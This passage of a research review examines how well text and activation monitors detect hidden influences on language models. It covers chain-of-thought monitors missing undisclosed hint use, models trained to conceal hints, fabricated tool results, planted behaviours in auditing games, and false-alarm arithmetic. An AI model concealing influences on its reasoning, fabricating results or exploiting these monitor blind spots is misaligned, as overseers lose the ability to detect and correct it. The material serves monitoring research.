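If two runs have the same prompt, trace and answer, but the professor influenced only one of them, a reader with only the text has to give the same verdict on both, even though the activations in the two runs might differ. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) makes the more general point that a reader of activations can outperform a reader of the transcript only on questions that the transcript leaves open.

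Even then, the activation reader has to get the details right, and an autoencoder's training does not require its descriptions to rule out close alternatives. Denamganaï tested this with an autoencoder's own reconstructor. In all 320 comparisons, the reconstructor matched an activation to its correct description rather than to one from another conversation. When the alternative was the same description with one claim falsified, it matched the activation to the original only 60.2 percent of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing with 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points. The test covered one autoencoder and only claims about the text, which a transcript reader could check anyway.

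How much a text reader misses depends heavily on the task. Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, gave seven reasoning models tasks with an irrelevant detail that changed their behaviour, such as a remark about an airline's labour practices. In one version, the prompt told the model to act on the detail and keep quiet about it. In the other, the detail appeared in passing. A monitor based on GPT-5 knew which detail to look for and read the traces. These are the shares of changed decisions, or of significantly shifted ratings, in which it detected the influence:

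| Task | Instructed to use and hide the detail | Detail mentioned in passing | In passing, with instructions to focus on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Ratings of essays, applicants and patients | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Hard exam questions, with a pattern in the example answers | 60% | 5% (six of seven models) | – |
| Choosing a software library | 94% | 93% | 57% |

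The instruction to hide the influence tended to appear in the trace, so the apparently harder case was often easier to detect. Instructions to focus on the task, which a developer might add to reduce bias, reduced the evidence of bias more than the bias itself. For everyday choices, these instructions cut detection to 5 percent, while the models switched almost as often as before.

Duzan and Cooper Stickland also multiply the true-positive rate by the true-negative rate, following Guan and colleagues (2025), and get 0.16 for everyday choices with the detail mentioned in passing. Since the true-positive rate was also about 0.16, the monitor must have raised very few false alarms. It missed the influence because the traces contained so little evidence of it, not because it flagged the wrong cases.

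Detection improved when the model needed written reasoning to use the detail. Duzan and Cooper Stickland split some of the remarks about everyday choices into chains of linked facts scattered through the prompt, and detection on these remarks rose from 12 to 51 percent. Most models had to write out their reasoning once the chains reached six steps, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 didn't have to until fifteen. Newer models can probably follow longer chains without writing anything out, which would fit the developers' reports of traces that are harder to monitor. The monitor also had only summaries of the Claude models' traces.

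Ferreira and colleagues also looked for reliance on hints in two target models that reason in a few hidden vectors and write no trace. They translated the vectors into words through each model's output layer. In mathematics, these translations were about as useful to a fine-tuned text reader as written reasoning. On common-sense questions, most of the translations were unreadable and didn't help.

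Activation probes were not reliable on every kind of question either. On unfamiliar mathematics problems, probes on the answer's tokens had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.91 for every type of target. On unfamiliar common-sense questions, the AUC was 0.76 for the model with written reasoning, and 0.74 and 0.53 for the two models with hidden reasoning.

A reader can also detect hints when the target gives no reasoning. A trained text reader reached an AUC of 0.87 in mathematics on a target that gave only answers. The target originally solved only a quarter of the problems, but by the end of its training on hints it solved nearly all of them when given a hint. The reader could probably treat a correct answer to a hard problem as a sign of a hint.

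In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar examined their version of Gemma 3 1B, which uses hints but never mentions them in its traces. It answers 98 percent of multiple-choice questions correctly with a hint and 38 percent without. They applied transcoders that other researchers had trained on the original Gemma. Transcoders are networks that approximate a model's computation with a small number of features. These failed to reproduce part of the altered model's activity, mainly in layers 20 to 23. The change was therefore detectable, but the part specific to the hint was about a tenth of the total, and the method couldn't separate it from harmless changes in format.

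Singhal and Kumar found that the errors followed nearly the same pattern with right and wrong hints (r = 0.971), and concluded that the model has a general mechanism for concealment. But a format change shared by both conditions could produce the same correlation. An auditor with this tool would know that someone had modified the model, but not that it had learned to use hints.

### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

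The main objection to auditing games is that fine-tuning on a narrow subject may leave a mark that natural behaviour lacks. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 33 fine-tuned models and their originals on the first few tokens of random web texts. For each of the first five positions j, they averaged the difference in activations:

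δⱼ = average of (fine-tuned activation at j − original activation at j).

The differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web texts were unrelated to it. When the researchers added δⱼ to a model's activations during generation, the output resembled the model's training data. An auditing agent that saw these results identified the broad subject for 91 percent of the models. The best agent that could only converse with the models did so for 39 percent, even with ten times as many exchanges.

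Minder and colleagues attribute the mark to overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can reduce its loss by representing baking all the time. Broad training, such as the kind used to make a chat model, left little or no mark. A reader could therefore do well in an auditing game by detecting a signal that would be missing from a model that acquired the same behaviour naturally. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives another reason for caution. On models fine-tuned on bad advice, the simple difference method, which requires no training, did better on average than both activation oracles and autoencoders.

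One reply is to dilute the training data. When Minder and colleagues mixed in as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text, their agents no longer identified the subject reliably. The secret-word models in *Activation Oracles* were trained on 90 percent ordinary chat, and the oracle still found some of the words. But dilution can weaken the behaviour as well as the mark that fine-tuning leaves. *Activation Oracles* also tested six models trained on half bad advice and half ordinary chat, and only one developed the wider misalignment that such advice can cause.

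AuditBench partly addresses this objection by planting behaviours in different ways. Half of the data for its conversation-trained models was ordinary conversation, and those were the models on which the activation tools gave almost no benefit. We would expect this result if the objection is right, although learning from demonstrations instead of descriptions may also have made a difference. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking that a planted behaviour appears reliably, that the model keeps its general abilities, and that its text and activations look natural on unrelated prompts. It reports that most of the earlier work it surveyed had not measured whether the activations looked natural.

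Failures in auditing games are still informative despite this objection, because a reader that misses an unusually visible behaviour will probably miss a natural one too. Successes need to be confirmed on behaviour that nobody planted, and the evidence from such behaviour is mixed. Besides the null result from CHIVE, there is *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), which tested autoencoders on an unmodified Qwen3-8B.

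In one test, Qwen had to retrieve a fact or check a status with a broken tool, and it sometimes made up a result without disclosing it. Some descriptions of its activations referred to "mock license records" or fake results. The false-positive rate on transcripts without a fabrication was about 1 percent. The test included only cases where Qwen fabricated reliably, and results varied a lot between training runs of the autoencoder.

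Each prompt in a second test had 30 exam questions with the right option marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong option marked. A judge had to tell from the autoencoder's description of the activation at the last square whether the mark had caused Qwen's wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing used 438 cases where it had and 438 where it hadn't, matched for difficulty. The judge's score improved only during the first 100 of the autoencoder's 500 training updates, and giving the autoencoder activations from more layers and earlier positions didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark. Finding a fabrication that a model represents as false may therefore be a more realistic goal than finding out why the model gave an answer.

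### When the behaviour is rare

All 56 AuditBench models have something to find, so its success rates don't show how often an auditor would accuse an innocent model. In ordinary use, most traces are innocent. Suppose a reader catches 90 percent of the traces with some misbehaviour, raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the others, and monitors a target that misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 traces. Among 100,000 traces:

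| | Traces | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With the behaviour | 100 | 90 |
| Without it | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,085 |

The share of correct alarms is 90 / 5,085, or 1.8 percent. In general, with sensitivity s, false-alarm rate f and a behaviour that occurs in a share p of traces, it is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

A false-alarm rate of 1 percent would raise the share of alarms that are correct to only about 8 percent. For half of the alarms to be correct, the rate would have to fall to 0.09 percent, and confirming that would take over 3,000 innocent traces with no false alarms. The test-awareness study's 50 coding sessions are far too few.

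Requiring a second reader to agree would raise the share of correct alarms to about 24 percent if that reader had the same error rates and its errors were independent. But two models that read the same trace will often make the same mistake, so a different kind of check is safer, such as rerunning the target without the suspected influence. Ten runs with the influence and ten without it for each of the 5,085 alarms would take about 100,000 runs, compared with two million for all the traces.
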